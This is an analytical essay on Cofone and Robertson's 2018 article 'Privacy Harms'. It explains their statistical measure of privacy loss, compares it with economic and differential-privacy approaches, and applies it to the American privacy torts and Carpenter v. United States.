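# Cofone and Robertson's "Privacy Harms" (2018) and its probabilistic account of privacy loss

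## The problem of defining a loss of privacy

*Privacy Harms*, by Ignacio Cofone and Adriana Robertson, proposes a way to measure how much privacy a person loses when someone else learns something about her. The article appeared in the *Hastings Law Journal* in May 2018, when Cofone was a postdoctoral fellow at New York University's Information Law Institute and Robertson taught in the law faculty and the business school at the University of Toronto. They draw their measure from statistics and economic theory and apply it to disputes in American privacy law. They consider only information privacy, by which they mean what other people know or can work out about someone.

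The practical problem arises in court. A plaintiff in a US federal court must have *standing*, which means she must show a concrete injury before the court will hear her case. This is easy for someone with a broken leg or an emptied bank account, but someone whose records a company has passed on may be able to show only that strangers now know more about her. Judges have dismissed many privacy suits because they found no harm, according to a leading casebook by Daniel Solove and Paul Schwartz that Cofone and Robertson cite. Plaintiffs who get a hearing can still fail to win damages. In *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, Calo (2010) collected the adjectives courts use to describe the harm they will compensate, including "actual", "specific", "material" and "special". In *Doe v. Chao* (2004), for instance, the Supreme Court held that only people who prove some actual damages can receive the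 minimum award under the federal Privacy Act.

Judges do have rules about which conduct to condemn. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue, and American common law has four that go under the name of privacy:

- Intrusion upon seclusion: obtaining information about someone by intrusive means.
- Public disclosure of private facts: publishing intimate facts about someone.
- False light: using true facts to create a false impression of someone.
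- Appropriation: using someone's name or picture commercially without her consent.

The idea behind the privacy torts, the legal wrongs for which a victim can sue, goes back to an 1890 article by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, who worried about the camera and argued for a "right to be let alone". But a judge cannot tell from a list of these wrongs what the victim has lost, or how much.

### Why privacy matters and when it shrinks

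Scholars have offered many definitions of privacy but agreed on none. Cofone and Robertson think this is partly because the question of why privacy is valuable gets confused with the question of what counts as losing it. Normative accounts address the first question. One holds that privacy protects autonomy, because a person who feels watched will limit what she thinks and does. Others appeal to personhood or intimacy. These accounts may well be right about the value of privacy, but autonomy is no easier to define than privacy is. A plaintiff who complains that a data leak injured her autonomy has not yet explained when she lost privacy or what event caused the loss.

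Descriptive accounts try to identify when a person has less privacy than before, and leave open whether the change is bad. Helen Nissenbaum, whose work on privacy Cofone and Robertson draw on throughout, had pointed out that this approach has the advantage of letting us observe that privacy has decreased without assuming an answer to whether it should have. Cofone and Robertson find three descriptive accounts in the literature, and the example of a patient with a diagnosis shows how they differ.

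If privacy is *limited access* to personal information, a patient has less of it as soon as her doctor knows what is wrong with her, even though she went to him to find out. If privacy is *control* over information, as Charles Fried argued in 1968, she keeps it when she chooses to tell the doctor but loses it when he tells her employer. Paul Schwartz objected that a person who clicks "agree" under terms she cannot understand has exercised control of a sort but may still suffer a violation of her privacy. Under Nissenbaum's account, *contextual integrity*, privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits the setting in which people shared it. The doctor may send the diagnosis to a specialist, but he breaks the norms under which the patient spoke to him if he sends it to an advertiser.

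Cofone and Robertson claim that all three accounts depend on people's ability to deduce our personal information, so a model of deduction will serve any of them. The claim fits limited access best. For control, they have to argue that a woman who confides in a friend has less control afterwards, even though she chose to confide. For contextual integrity, they suggest looking at whether she minds. If she does not, the information presumably reached the observer through an appropriate channel. That inference looks shaky, because a tax evader minds when his bank reports his interest income, yet the report may be entirely proper. Calling a channel "appropriate" is also a value judgement, so contextual integrity does not quite fit in a list of neutral descriptions.

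### Posner's case against privacy

Economists were much less sympathetic to privacy. In *An Economic Theory of Privacy* (1978), Richard Posner described privacy and prying as two goods that people will give something up to get. He assumed that people want privacy for what it gets them. He wrote that one could also treat both goods as things people simply like, such as turnips or beer, but he thought economists had no means of analysing tastes.

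In Posner's view, privacy very often gives people the chance to mislead. People "sell" themselves to employers, lenders and future spouses much as merchants sell goods. A worker may hide a serious illness from his employer, or a man may hide his sterility from his fiancée. The other party then enters a bargain that they might have refused or struck on different terms. Posner saw no more economic reason to let people conceal material facts about themselves than to let merchants misdescribe their goods. *The Economics of Privacy*, a survey of the field by Acquisti, Taylor and Wagman, illustrates the inefficiency with hiring. An employer who cannot learn an applicant's real background makes a worse choice and bears the cost of the applicant's hidden shortcomings.

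Posner allowed exceptions. He would protect trade secrets, because secrecy rewards people who invest in producing useful information. He would restrict eavesdropping, because people who expect to be overheard speak guardedly, so everyone communicates worse and the eavesdropper learns little anyway. And he would let people keep their bodies from view, since most of them dislike being seen naked even when they have nothing shameful to hide. This last exception is awkward for him, because it rests on the kind of taste for privacy he had set aside. He answered that, nakedness aside, few people are reticent in general. He noted that some people delight in talking about themselves to a stranger on an aeroplane or a ski lift. He thought they become reticent with friends and colleagues who could use what they hear.

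Other economists answered Posner on his own ground, without assuming that anyone likes privacy. Hirshleifer argued that people may spend too much on finding things out about one another, since knowledge that merely moves wealth from the ignorant to the informed adds nothing to the total. Acquisti and colleagues illustrate a related waste with business-school grades. Students differ in ability on a scale from 0 to 1, and good grades cost the weaker ones more effort. If employers can see the grades, students work for them in order to prove their ability; in equilibrium each earns a wage equal to her ability and spends half of it, in effect, on effort. If the school keeps grades secret, employers pay everyone the average and nobody wastes any effort. The ablest student nets one half under disclosure, so whenever average ability is at least one half, secrecy leaves no student worse off. (The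 example assumes that working for grades does nothing to make a student more productive.)

Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Public Goods, Social Pressure, and the Choice Between Privacy and Publicity*, built a fuller model. Each person decides how much of some activity to undertake. She cares about the activity itself, the public good that everyone's actions produce together, and what others infer about her from her choice. If others can see the choice, she distorts it to look better. The distortion can be useful with charitable gifts, because it raises donations. But people who fear that others will think them unreliable get less treatment for drug abuse than they need, which harms them and deprives the public of the benefit of their recovery. Privacy is the better policy in that case, although nobody in the model values privacy for its own sake.

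### What Cofone and Robertson keep and what they add

Cofone and Robertson keep this tradition's modeling approach: a person has a characteristic that others cannot see, an observer draws inferences from what he can see, and preferences are simple enough to put into an equation. As in Posner's account, someone in their model may still want privacy in order to hide something.

Cofone and Robertson then add what Posner left out, a taste for privacy itself. Their examples are a friend who puts a sticker over her webcam, a colleague who stays off social media because it involves "too much sharing", and a relative who uses an encrypted messaging app. They argue that such people would feel worse without their precautions even if nobody ever used the information against them. The examples do not prove this, because fear of misuse would explain the same behaviour, and Cofone and Robertson simply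 ask the reader to put that fear aside. Their hunch about strangers is also the opposite of Posner's. They suppose that a woman may hardly mind her partner learning a fact that would trouble her a good deal if a stranger in the street knew it. Neither work contains data that would settle the matter.

Cofone and Robertson also treat privacy as a matter of degree. When an acquaintance learns one fact about a woman, she loses some of her privacy but not all of it. The California Supreme Court had taken this view in *Sanders v. ABC* (1999), where it denied that privacy is "binary" for purposes of the intrusion tort.

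Cofone and Robertson describe their model as the first "in this literature" on both points. Daughety and Reinganum's model does not contradict that claim, because it treats actions as either visible or hidden, with a variant in which each person chooses, and they state that they assume no taste for privacy. Two other models are harder to reconcile with the claim. In a 2006 model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, which Daughety and Reinganum describe, one parameter sets how observable a person's action is. Ali and Bénabou (2016), in *Image Versus Information*, derive an optimal degree of privacy. Publicity pushes people to contribute more to public goods, but it also makes it harder for a government to learn what they really value, so some privacy is always worth keeping, and more of it in a society whose values change fast. However, both models vary the visibility of an action, while Cofone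 and Robertson vary how much an observer knows about a person.

Closer forerunners come from mechanism design, a field between economics and computer science that studies rules, such as those for auctions and elections, under which self-interested people will report the truth. Pai and Roth's *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) surveys models in which people's utility, the economist's measure of how well off they are, depends partly on their level of privacy. Much of this work relies on differential privacy, a standard that limits how much one person's data can change the probabilities of an analysis's possible results. The limit can be tight or loose, so privacy under this standard is already a matter of degree.

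In *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011), Chen, Chong and colleagues wrote each person's utility as the sum of two parts, one for the outcome and one for what the outcome reveals about her. In an election that publishes only the winner's name, a voter whose ballot could hardly have changed the result reveals almost nothing, so she loses almost no utility from the disclosure. *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design* (2011), by Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky, also concerns people whose utility falls when they lose privacy. Chen and colleagues discuss a proposal by Xiao to measure this loss of utility as the mutual information between a person's hidden characteristic and the outcome, which is the average amount by which seeing the outcome reduces uncertainty about that characteristic. This is very nearly Cofone and Robertson's idea, but with a different measure of uncertainty.

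So neither claim to priority holds for economic theory at large. Both are easier to defend if "this literature" means the law and economics of privacy. Even Acquisti and colleagues, who accept that people value privacy partly for its own sake, do not focus on innate desires for it. A privacy term in a utility function does not show *why* a person wants privacy, and could stand for consequences that she expects later, but this is equally true of Cofone and Robertson's own function. They interpret the preference as intrinsic, but the algebra would be the same if it were instrumental. Their more secure contribution is bringing this kind of measure into legal doctrine.

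If people dislike being known in itself, a court needs a way to separate that dislike from the damage that may follow. Cofone and Robertson draw on Calo's 2011 essay for this distinction. Calo defines *subjective* privacy harm as the unwanted perception of observation, such as the anxiety or embarrassment of tenants who discover that their landlord has been recording them. *Objective* privacy harm is the unanticipated or coerced use of information about a person against her, as in identity theft. He compares subjective harm to assault, which is the anticipation of a blow, and objective harm to battery. He also thinks one can measure a subjective harm by asking how much observation the person perceived and how strongly she objected to it.

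Cofone and Robertson concentrate on what Calo calls subjective privacy harms. They treat his objective harms as consequential harms, meaning damage to other interests that a loss of privacy made possible. Their concept of privacy loss does not exactly match Calo's subjective harm, however, because his depends on what the victim perceives and theirs depends on what the observer learns. If nobody ever notices a Peeping Tom, Calo questions whether his victim suffers a privacy harm, but for Cofone and Robertson she has certainly lost privacy, since the man now knows more about her. A man with a paranoid delusion of surveillance can suffer privacy harm on Calo's view, but he has lost no privacy on Cofone and Robertson's account because no observer has learned anything about him.

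Measuring what an observer learns requires a way to describe what he believes. Suppose that a man wants to know a woman's age, which Cofone and Robertson would call her *type*. He thinks that 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 are equally likely. These probabilities are his *prior*. Then he hears something that rules out 30 and 70. This information is a *signal*, and his updated beliefs, now divided equally among 40, 50 and 60, are his *posterior*. His best guess is 50 both before and after, but he has become more certain of it. The *standard deviation* measures how widely his beliefs spread around their average, and here it falls from about 14 years to about 8. In Cofone and Robertson's model, the standard deviation of his beliefs is the woman's level of privacy with respect to him.

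## A job applicant and an employer: how the model measures privacy loss

Cofone and Robertson explain their model with a job application. Abby knows how good an employee she would be, and Ben, who is thinking of hiring her, would like to know too. The model calls this quality her type. Ben cannot observe it directly, but he has a fair idea of how good the workers in the area are and how much they vary. At first he can only assume that Abby is like the rest of them. Then he picks up signals, such as where she went to college, how many jobs she has had in the past year, and whether she has a felony conviction. Each signal usually narrows the range of answers he finds plausible, though none is conclusive.

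In the basic model, the applicant's type is a single number. That number can still summarize many facts about her, as a car's price summarizes many facts about the car.

### The formula

To get a formula, Cofone and Robertson assume that the quality of workers follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. They assume that Ben's signals do too, and that these scatter around the truth about Abby and are right on average. Her privacy after he has seen N signals is then

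σ_N = σ_0·s / √(s² + N·σ_0²)

- σ_N is the standard deviation of Ben's beliefs after N signals.
- σ_0 is the standard deviation of his beliefs before he sees any signal. It equals the spread of quality among workers in general.
- s is the standard deviation of a single signal, so a large s means that signals are unreliable.

If the last k of those signals are new, the privacy loss they cause is the standard deviation before Ben saw them minus the standard deviation afterwards, or σ_(N−k) − σ_N.

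Suppose Ben rates workers on a scale where the average is 10, and σ_0 and s both equal 3. Abby starts with a privacy level of 3. One signal lowers it to 2.12, a second to 1.73 and a third to 1.5, so the three losses are 0.88, 0.39 and 0.23. Cofone and Robertson compare the first signal to a first impression, which usually shapes an opinion the most. Three signals halve Abby's privacy, but Ben would need twelve more to halve it again. Her privacy would reach zero only if he kept collecting signals forever.

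Some signals can reveal more than others. If s were 1 instead of 3, a single signal would reduce Abby's privacy from 3 to 0.95. Cofone and Robertson give the example of a game of strip poker in which Evan keeps losing to Douglas. Douglas learns very little about Evan's body when Evan takes off a sock, and even less from the second sock, because he has already seen the other foot. He learns much more when Evan takes off his shirt. The formula can't account for the second sock revealing less than the first, because it assumes that signals are independent. The article's appendix shows how to drop this assumption, though the calculations become longer.

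The formula includes the number of signals but not their content, although Ben's best guess about Abby does depend on their content. With the numbers above, his guess after one signal is halfway between the population average of 10 and the signal, so a signal of 14 moves it to 12 and a signal of 8 moves it to 9. The standard deviation falls to 2.12 in both cases, so Abby loses the same amount of privacy whether the signal misleads Ben or informs him.

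### When a loss becomes a harm

The model so far doesn't imply that Abby minds losing privacy, so Cofone and Robertson add a utility function U(σ, y), where σ is her privacy and y is everything else she values. They assume that she prefers more privacy to less. A privacy loss is a fall in σ, and a privacy harm is the drop in Abby's utility that this fall causes by itself. (Cofone's later work defines harm differently, as a loss that is also wrongful.) If Ben discovers that she has an illness and turns her down, her lost wages are a consequential harm, in addition to whatever she feels about his knowing.

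A privacy loss need not cause harm. Someone who says she has "nothing to hide" may be truthfully reporting that her utility stays the same when others learn about her. If nobody valued privacy for its own sake, the model would reduce to Posner's. A person may also accept a loss because she gets something in return. Abby may tell Ben all about her previous jobs because she wants him to hire her, and if he does, she can end up better off despite having less privacy. Friends exchange confidences for similar reasons. Cofone and Robertson count the resulting intimacy as a benefit of giving up privacy, not as a gain in privacy.

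Cofone and Robertson also assume that privacy, like most goods, has diminishing returns, so Abby values each remaining bit of it more as it runs out. Each new signal can hurt her more or less than the one before, because it takes away less privacy, but privacy that she values more. The appendix shows that either effect can be larger. The table continues the example with three utility functions that satisfy their assumptions. The units differ between columns, so only the trend within each column is meaningful.

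| Signal | Privacy loss | Harm if U = √σ | Harm if U = −1/σ² | Harm if U = −1/σ³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Second | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Third | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The harm shrinks with each signal in the first case, stays the same in the second and grows in the third. So a judge who knows only that people value their last remaining privacy most cannot tell whether a tenth signal harms the victim more than the first did. That depends on how steeply her valuation rises as she loses privacy, and the article offers no way to find out.

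### Several traits and several observers

An employer usually wants to know more than one thing. Cofone and Robertson allow the type to be a list of traits, each with its own standard deviation, and measure the loss for each separately. Because traits are often correlated, one signal can cause several losses. If two traits have a correlation of 0.8 and both follow bell curves, an observer who learns the first exactly also reduces his standard deviation for the second by 40%. Abby may therefore reveal a good deal about one trait by willingly disclosing another.

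The model does not add these losses up, and it is hard to see how it could, because a standard deviation is measured in the units of the trait. Ben's uncertainty about Abby's age is in years, and his uncertainty about her savings is in dollars. How much weight each loss gets has to depend on Abby's preferences.

Preferences also account for differences between contexts. Abby can have one level of privacy with respect to her employer and another with respect to her husband, and the extended utility function has a separate term for each. If Abby doesn't know how much Ben has already found out, she weighs the possibilities by their likelihood, as economists assume people do with any other risk.

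### An allegation out of left field

Cofone and Robertson themselves raise the most awkward case for their measure. In 2015 the press reported an allegation that David Cameron, the former British prime minister, had engaged in bestiality as a student. They imagine an ordinary observer, Angela, who had never thought about the question and would have put the odds close to zero. Reading the allegation makes her less sure, which raises the standard deviation of her beliefs, so in the model Cameron has *more* privacy than before. They add that this holds "even if the allegation is true".

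The baseline formula cannot produce this result. Since σ_N falls as N rises regardless of the signals' content, every signal about Cameron would reduce his privacy. Two contradictory signals would leave Ben as confident about Abby as two that agreed. Cofone and Robertson need the more general definition in their appendix, which lets an observer's beliefs follow any distribution and still measures privacy as the standard deviation of those beliefs.

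A yes/no fact is the simplest example of a distribution with a different shape. If we write 1 for yes and 0 for no, and Angela gives "yes" a probability of p, her standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Cofone and Robertson give no figures for her beliefs, but suppose she starts at 0.1% and the allegation takes her to 10%. Her standard deviation rises from 0.03 to 0.30. If solid evidence then makes her 99% sure, her standard deviation falls to 0.10, which is still three times its starting value. By the model's measure, the man has therefore gained privacy overall, even though Angela is now almost certain of his secret if the allegation is true.

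The model would record a loss only if she became more than 99.9% sure. Even then the loss could not exceed 0.03, because Cameron had only that much privacy on this point to begin with. Someone who thought Abby equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, and then discovers which she prefers, can cause a loss of as much as 0.5. The measure therefore gives the least weight to rare secrets, which are often the ones people most want to keep. Cofone and Robertson could answer that Abby's preferences may make a small loss on one trait matter more than a large loss on another. That would help with the small losses, but preferences that favour privacy cannot turn a recorded gain into a harm.

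Their discussion of Bill Cosby has the same difficulty. They use the accusations of sexual abuse against him to show that signals have diminishing effects. After ten women had accused him, an eleventh accusation would plausibly have hardly changed an observer's beliefs. But the public had known Cosby as "America's Dad", so the first accusations presumably surprised people much as the allegation about Cameron surprised Angela, and by the same reasoning would have increased his privacy.

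Cofone and Robertson say they concentrate on the more common situation, in which more information gives a clearer picture. This is true on average, because an observer who updates correctly can never expect a signal to increase the variance of his beliefs (the square of the standard deviation). Surprises of this size are also rare. If Angela puts the probability at 0.1%, she must think there is at most a 1% chance of soon seeing evidence that raises it to 10%. But people do not sue over the average signal, so the plaintiff in a privacy case is quite likely to be the one person in a thousand about whom something surprising came out.

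Cofone and Robertson's main reply is that the damage to Cameron is reputational. Angela's beliefs about his type shift downwards as well as spreading out, and the downward shift harms his reputation. If the allegation is false, he may be glad to give up some privacy to refute it. This reply works well for a false allegation but is incomplete for a true one, because Cofone and Robertson describe reputational harms as *undeserved* attacks on someone's public image. By that definition, a man whose real secret gets out has suffered no reputational harm, and under the model he has lost no privacy either. Some secrets do not affect reputation. A woman who has quietly won the lottery may not want her neighbours to know, though they would think no worse of her. If their belief that she won goes from 0.1% to 99%, she has suffered neither kind of injury under the model.

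Twelve pages later, Cofone and Robertson describe the case differently. Disclosing "a true and embarrassing fact about his preferences", they write, would have narrowed people's beliefs about Cameron, and further information would only have harmed him more. This later passage seems to rely on observers having come closer to the truth, which the standard deviation does not measure. One could also reconcile the two passages by supposing that an allegation leaves room for doubt and a disclosure leaves none, but that seems less likely because the numbers above show how little doubt can remain.

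### Confidence and accuracy

Computer scientists had already separated these two ideas. In *Quantifying Location Privacy*, Shokri, Theodorakopoulos and colleagues (2011) studied an observer who tries to work out where phone users have been from blurred or partly deleted records. He assigns a probability to each place. His *certainty* depends on how concentrated those probabilities are. His *correctness* depends on how far his guesses are, on average, from where the user really was. If the user did something unusual that day, the observer may be certain and wrong. Shokri and colleagues argue that only correctness measures the user's privacy. They found that entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, was a poor guide to observers' actual success. In *On the Measurement of Privacy as an Attacker's Estimation Error*, Rebollo-Monedero, Parra-Arnau and colleagues (2011) proposed the observer's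 error as a general definition of privacy.

Cofone and Robertson do not apply such a measure to their examples, but the calculation is short. It averages the squared distance between the truth and each answer the observer considers possible, weighted by the probability he gives each answer. If he gives a yes/no fact probability p of being true, the result is 1 − p when the fact is true and p when it is false.

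| Angela's belief in the allegation | Standard deviation | Average squared error if true | Average squared error if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

If the allegation is true, the error falls at each step and Cameron loses nearly all his privacy on the point. If it is false, the error rises, so his privacy does not fall. This fits Cofone and Robertson's view that someone who learns a falsehood about a woman may damage her reputation but does not reduce her privacy. Measuring privacy by the standard deviation conflicts with that view. If an observer went from 0.1% to 99.99% sure of a false rumour, the standard deviation would end at 0.01 and the model would record a privacy loss.

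The two measures can also give conflicting results for Abby. Suppose she deserves a 13 on Ben's scale and he receives the misleading signal of 8. He becomes more confident, with his standard deviation falling from 3 to 2.12, but his average squared error rises from 18 to 20.5 because his guess is worse.

Measuring error has a serious drawback in court, because someone has to know the truth to calculate it. A plaintiff suing a company for leaking her secret would have to confirm the secret to prove her loss, whereas the standard deviation requires evidence only of what the observer believes. Knowing the truth is less of a problem for an organisation that already holds the data and wants to publish statistics from it. Bon, Bailie and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Persuasive Privacy*. They score an observer's beliefs against the true data before and after a release, and treat the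 improvement in score as the loss of privacy. They note that the change in score can be negative, since a release with random noise sometimes misleads the observer.

### Two other formal measures

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect a published result by restricting the procedure that produces it. If one person's record changes, the probability of any given output may change by a factor of at most e^ε, where the data holder chooses ε. As Bell, Johnston and colleagues point out in *Bayesian Adversarial Privacy* (2026), this condition makes no reference to prior information, so applying it does not require knowing what the observer thought beforehand.

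*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) reports, however, that differential privacy does limit how far a data release can move the odds of an observer who already knows every record except his target's. If the limit is a factor of two, a belief of 0.1% can rise to at most about 0.2%. Angela's odds rose by a factor of about 111 when her belief went from 0.1% to 10%, so a measure based on odds would register the allegation as a very large change, whatever happened to her standard deviation.

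But differential privacy measures something different from Cofone and Robertson's model. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) gives the example of a health study that leads an insurer to raise premiums for smokers. The insurer would charge Alice more whether or not she had taken part, so differential privacy does not count this against the study. In Cofone and Robertson's model, Alice loses privacy when an insurer who knows she smokes can estimate her health more precisely, regardless of whose data he learned from. Their model also applies to a single leaked letter, where differential privacy would be of little use because it is a guarantee about procedures that add randomness to their results.

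Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, come much closer to Cofone and Robertson. They model an online platform that buys personal data to estimate each user's type, and define *leaked information* as the fall in the average squared error of the platform's best estimate. With bell curves, this is the fall in variance. By this measure, Abby's three signals would leak 4.5, 1.5 and 0.75. Users dislike leaks in proportion to how much they value privacy, and their reasons may include simply wanting to keep things to themselves.

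They average the error over all the types a user might have and all the data the platform might receive, so extra data can never increase the average error, and a gain like Cameron's cannot occur. Because it is an average, the measure also does not show whether a platform is wrong about a particular user.

Acemoglu and colleagues use this measure to study a loss that Abby cannot prevent by keeping quiet. When a user shares her data, she also reveals something about people who resemble her. Suppose two users are equally hard to predict, each one's data is a noisy signal of her type, and the noise varies as much as the types do. If their types are unrelated, the platform must pay each user half of what she would want for complete disclosure. If their types are identical and both sell, it must pay each only a sixth of what she would want for complete disclosure, because the other's data already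 reveals much of what hers would. The low price reflects how little privacy each user has left to protect, so it is poor evidence that she never cared about her privacy.

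## The privacy torts and Carpenter: what the model implies for American law

Cofone and Robertson first apply their model to the four privacy torts, asking whose beliefs about the victim change and how. Suppose that Ben breaks into Abby's home before interviewing her. He sees a family photograph that suggests she is caring and a pile of dirty clothes that suggests she is untidy. Abby loses privacy because Ben is now more certain what she is like. If he instead tells Caroline private facts about Abby's life, Caroline learns about Abby, but Ben learns nothing new. Abby loses privacy to Caroline but sues Ben, which Cofone and Robertson think is right because he caused the loss.

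False light and appropriation mainly involve misleading people. Someone who arranges true facts to give Caroline a false impression of Abby may leave Caroline less sure about Abby, and will probably lower her opinion of Abby. If a company uses Abby's picture in an advertisement without her consent, Dennis may see it and wrongly infer that she is connected with the product. His opinion of her could rise or fall. In both cases the harm comes from shifting the average of someone's beliefs, whatever happens to their spread. Cofone and Robertson therefore say that only intrusion and disclosure protect a true privacy interest, while false light and appropriation protect a reputational one.

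This division depends on whether the observer learns something true, a distinction the formula alone doesn't make because it also counts misleading signals as privacy losses. The formula also fits appropriation loosely. A woman may object to a company profiting from her face even if nobody who sees the advertisement draws a false conclusion about her, and no change in anyone's beliefs explains her objection.

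### Sorting the cases

Cofone and Robertson support their division with nine landmark common-law cases that often appear in privacy casebooks.

| Case | Privacy torts | Result for the plaintiff | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavesich v. New England Life (1905) | Appropriation | Won | Reputation |
| Sidis v. F-R Publishing (1940) | Disclosure | Lost | Privacy |
| Time v. Hill (1967) | False light | Lost | Reputation |
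| Nader v. General Motors (1970) | Intrusion | Won | Privacy |
| Dietemann v. Time (1971) | Intrusion | Won | Privacy |
| Neff v. Time (1976) | Disclosure, appropriation | Lost both | Both |
| Hustler v. Falwell (1988) | Appropriation | Lost | Reputation |
| Shulman v. Group W (1998) | Disclosure, intrusion | Won on intrusion only | Privacy |
| Steinbuch v. Cutler (2008) | Disclosure, false light | Discovery only | Both |

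Cofone and Robertson count it in favour of the division that seven of the nine cases involve a single interest. But six of those seven involve only one privacy tort, and because the interests were assigned by tort, those six could not have involved both. Only Neff, Shulman and Steinbuch combine two privacy torts, and two of those three involve both interests. Plaintiffs who combined torts at random would produce the same proportion, since four of the six possible pairs of torts involve both interests.

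Defamation is better evidence, because it is a separate tort that protects reputation against false statements. Plaintiffs also claimed defamation in Pavesich and Hustler, both reputation cases, and in none of the other seven, though two cases aren't many. Cofone and Robertson also suggest that courts may find reputational harms easier to handle than privacy harms. If anything, their table supports the opposite view, since three of the four plaintiffs who won something won on intrusion.

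They then sort five cases that arose under statutes, putting *New York Times v. NASA*, *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* and *Bartnicki v. Vopper* under privacy and two actions against the website Spokeo under reputation. Cofone and Robertson supply the torts in this second table as analogies; the plaintiffs did not claim them. The NASA case, for example, began with a newspaper's freedom-of-information request about an accident, but they treat the interest of the astronauts' families as a disclosure claim. Their choice of analogies explains the neat split among the five cases, which they call "unlikely to be a coincidence".

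### Truth, correction and proof of harm

The division also affects how courts should treat the truth. In *Florida Star* (1989), the Supreme Court sided with a Jacksonville newspaper that had published the name of a sexual assault victim, which a Florida statute prohibited. The majority thought it would be perverse for the First Amendment to give a truthful report less protection than a defamatory falsehood. Cofone and Robertson reply that the report harmed the victim's privacy because it was true. If the newspaper had named the wrong woman, her reputation might have suffered, but readers would have learned nothing about her. So truth should not defeat a privacy claim, although it should matter a great deal to a reputational one.

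This argument shows that the victim lost something, but not that she should have won, because the majority was concerned with the value of the speech, and the model has no term for what readers gain from a true report. Cofone and Robertson accept this in a footnote, where they take no position on whether the First Amendment should have protected the newspaper and say only that courts should make the trade-off explicit. Elsewhere they hint at an answer by suggesting that the harm to the victim may have been substantial and the social benefit of knowing her name small. Their argument also has the same problem with surprises as the Cameron example, because few readers would have suspected this particular woman beforehand.

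In Shulman, the California Supreme Court separated the value of a story from the way journalists obtained it. A camera operator had filmed a helicopter rescue after a car accident while a nurse wore a microphone, and the footage aired on television. The court rejected the disclosure claim because the material was newsworthy. It let the intrusion claim proceed because the press had no constitutional privilege to intrude on the victims to get the recordings.

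The Spokeo litigation illustrates how correcting misleading information can restore someone's reputation while reducing their privacy. Spokeo compiled public information about people into profiles, and a man named Robins sued it under the Fair Credit Reporting Act for failing to take reasonable steps to make its information accurate. Because the dispute was about errors in the profiles, not their existence, Cofone and Robertson treat it as reputational. Suppose Abby deserves a 10 on Ben's scale, and a misleading profile affects him like a signal of 4. With the numbers used earlier, his estimate of her drops from 10 to 7. Four accurate signals of 10 raise it to 9. But they also reduce his standard deviation from 2.12 to 1.22, so Abby recovers most of her reputation and loses more privacy.

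The woman in Florida Star has no such remedy. More true information about her would only add to the harm. At best, she can wait for people to forget, which they may not if the information is online. Posner had argued that the cure for a false impression is more information, not more privacy. Cofone and Robertson think he is right in principle about reputation, but they still want a legal rule against misleading people, because people have limited time and attention and many who saw the false version will never see the correction.

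The third consequence concerns proof. A plaintiff who brings a privacy tort claim doesn't have to prove a separate harm, whereas a plaintiff in a libel case must prove damage to her reputation. Cofone and Robertson would keep the presumption of harm for intrusion and disclosure. For false light and appropriation, they would require some indication that people think less of the plaintiff. Abby would then have no claim if the advertisement that used her picture made people admire her, a result that seems hard to justify for the sake of a tidier theory. Even for intrusion, the presumption goes beyond the model, in which people can lose privacy without minding. It is still a sensible rule of evidence, because someone who doesn't mind is unlikely to sue.

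Robins had to litigate whether he had been harmed before any court reached the merits. In 2016 the Supreme Court sent his case back because the appeals court had not considered whether his injury was concrete enough for standing. The appeals court decided in 2017 that it was. Cofone and Robertson report this in a footnote, though their table lists the case as lost.

### Telling one person and telling everyone

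The second area of law is police investigation. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which agents recorded a man's call from a telephone booth, government intrusion on a "reasonable expectation of privacy" has counted as a search, which usually requires a warrant. Under the third-party doctrine, however, people have no such expectation about information they voluntarily gave to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979).

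When the article appeared, the Court was about to decide whether the doctrine covered the movements of a mobile phone. Phones connect constantly to nearby antennas, and carriers keep time-stamped records that show roughly where each phone has been. Prosecutors investigating a string of robberies obtained Timothy Carpenter's records without a warrant. They used court orders under a statute that requires only reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant, a lower standard than the probable cause needed for a warrant.

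The government asked for 152 days of location data and received fewer, although Cofone and Robertson write that it procured all 152. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Carpenter v. United States*, one carrier received an order for 152 days and produced 127, while a second received an order for seven days and produced two. Together they handed over 12,898 location points, an average of 101 a day.

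In the model, each observer has his own beliefs. If Abby tells Ben a secret, Ben's beliefs about it narrow but Caroline's don't change. Abby may have told Ben to gain a closer friendship, but she gains nothing when Caroline finds out. The third-party doctrine uses the first loss of privacy to justify a second, which Cofone and Robertson call illogical. Carpenter's carrier could tell where he had been, but the police couldn't until they had its records. Cofone and Robertson also cite Terry Bollea, the wrestler known as Hulk Hogan, whom a jury awarded $115 million after the news site Gawker released a recording of him having sex. If the doctrine governed private lawsuits, Bollea would have had no privacy to lose, because someone else was in the room.

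Cofone and Robertson trace the mistake to an all-or-nothing view of privacy. It is at least as much a mistake about observers, because the example of Abby's secret works just as well if each person either knows it or doesn't, provided we keep track of who knows. Degrees of privacy matter more for deciding how much location data the police can collect before a court should call it a search.

### Strict liability and normal social interactions

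Courts need a yes-or-no answer even if privacy is a matter of degree. Cofone and Robertson point out that the law often puts cutoffs on a continuum, as when criminal codes divide culpability into purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. They take their own cutoff from tort law. Under *strict liability*, a factory pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, and can avoid the risk only by shutting down, while under *negligence* it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. They compare the third-party doctrine to strict liability because Abby loses her protection however carefully she chooses her confidant, and can keep it only by telling no one.

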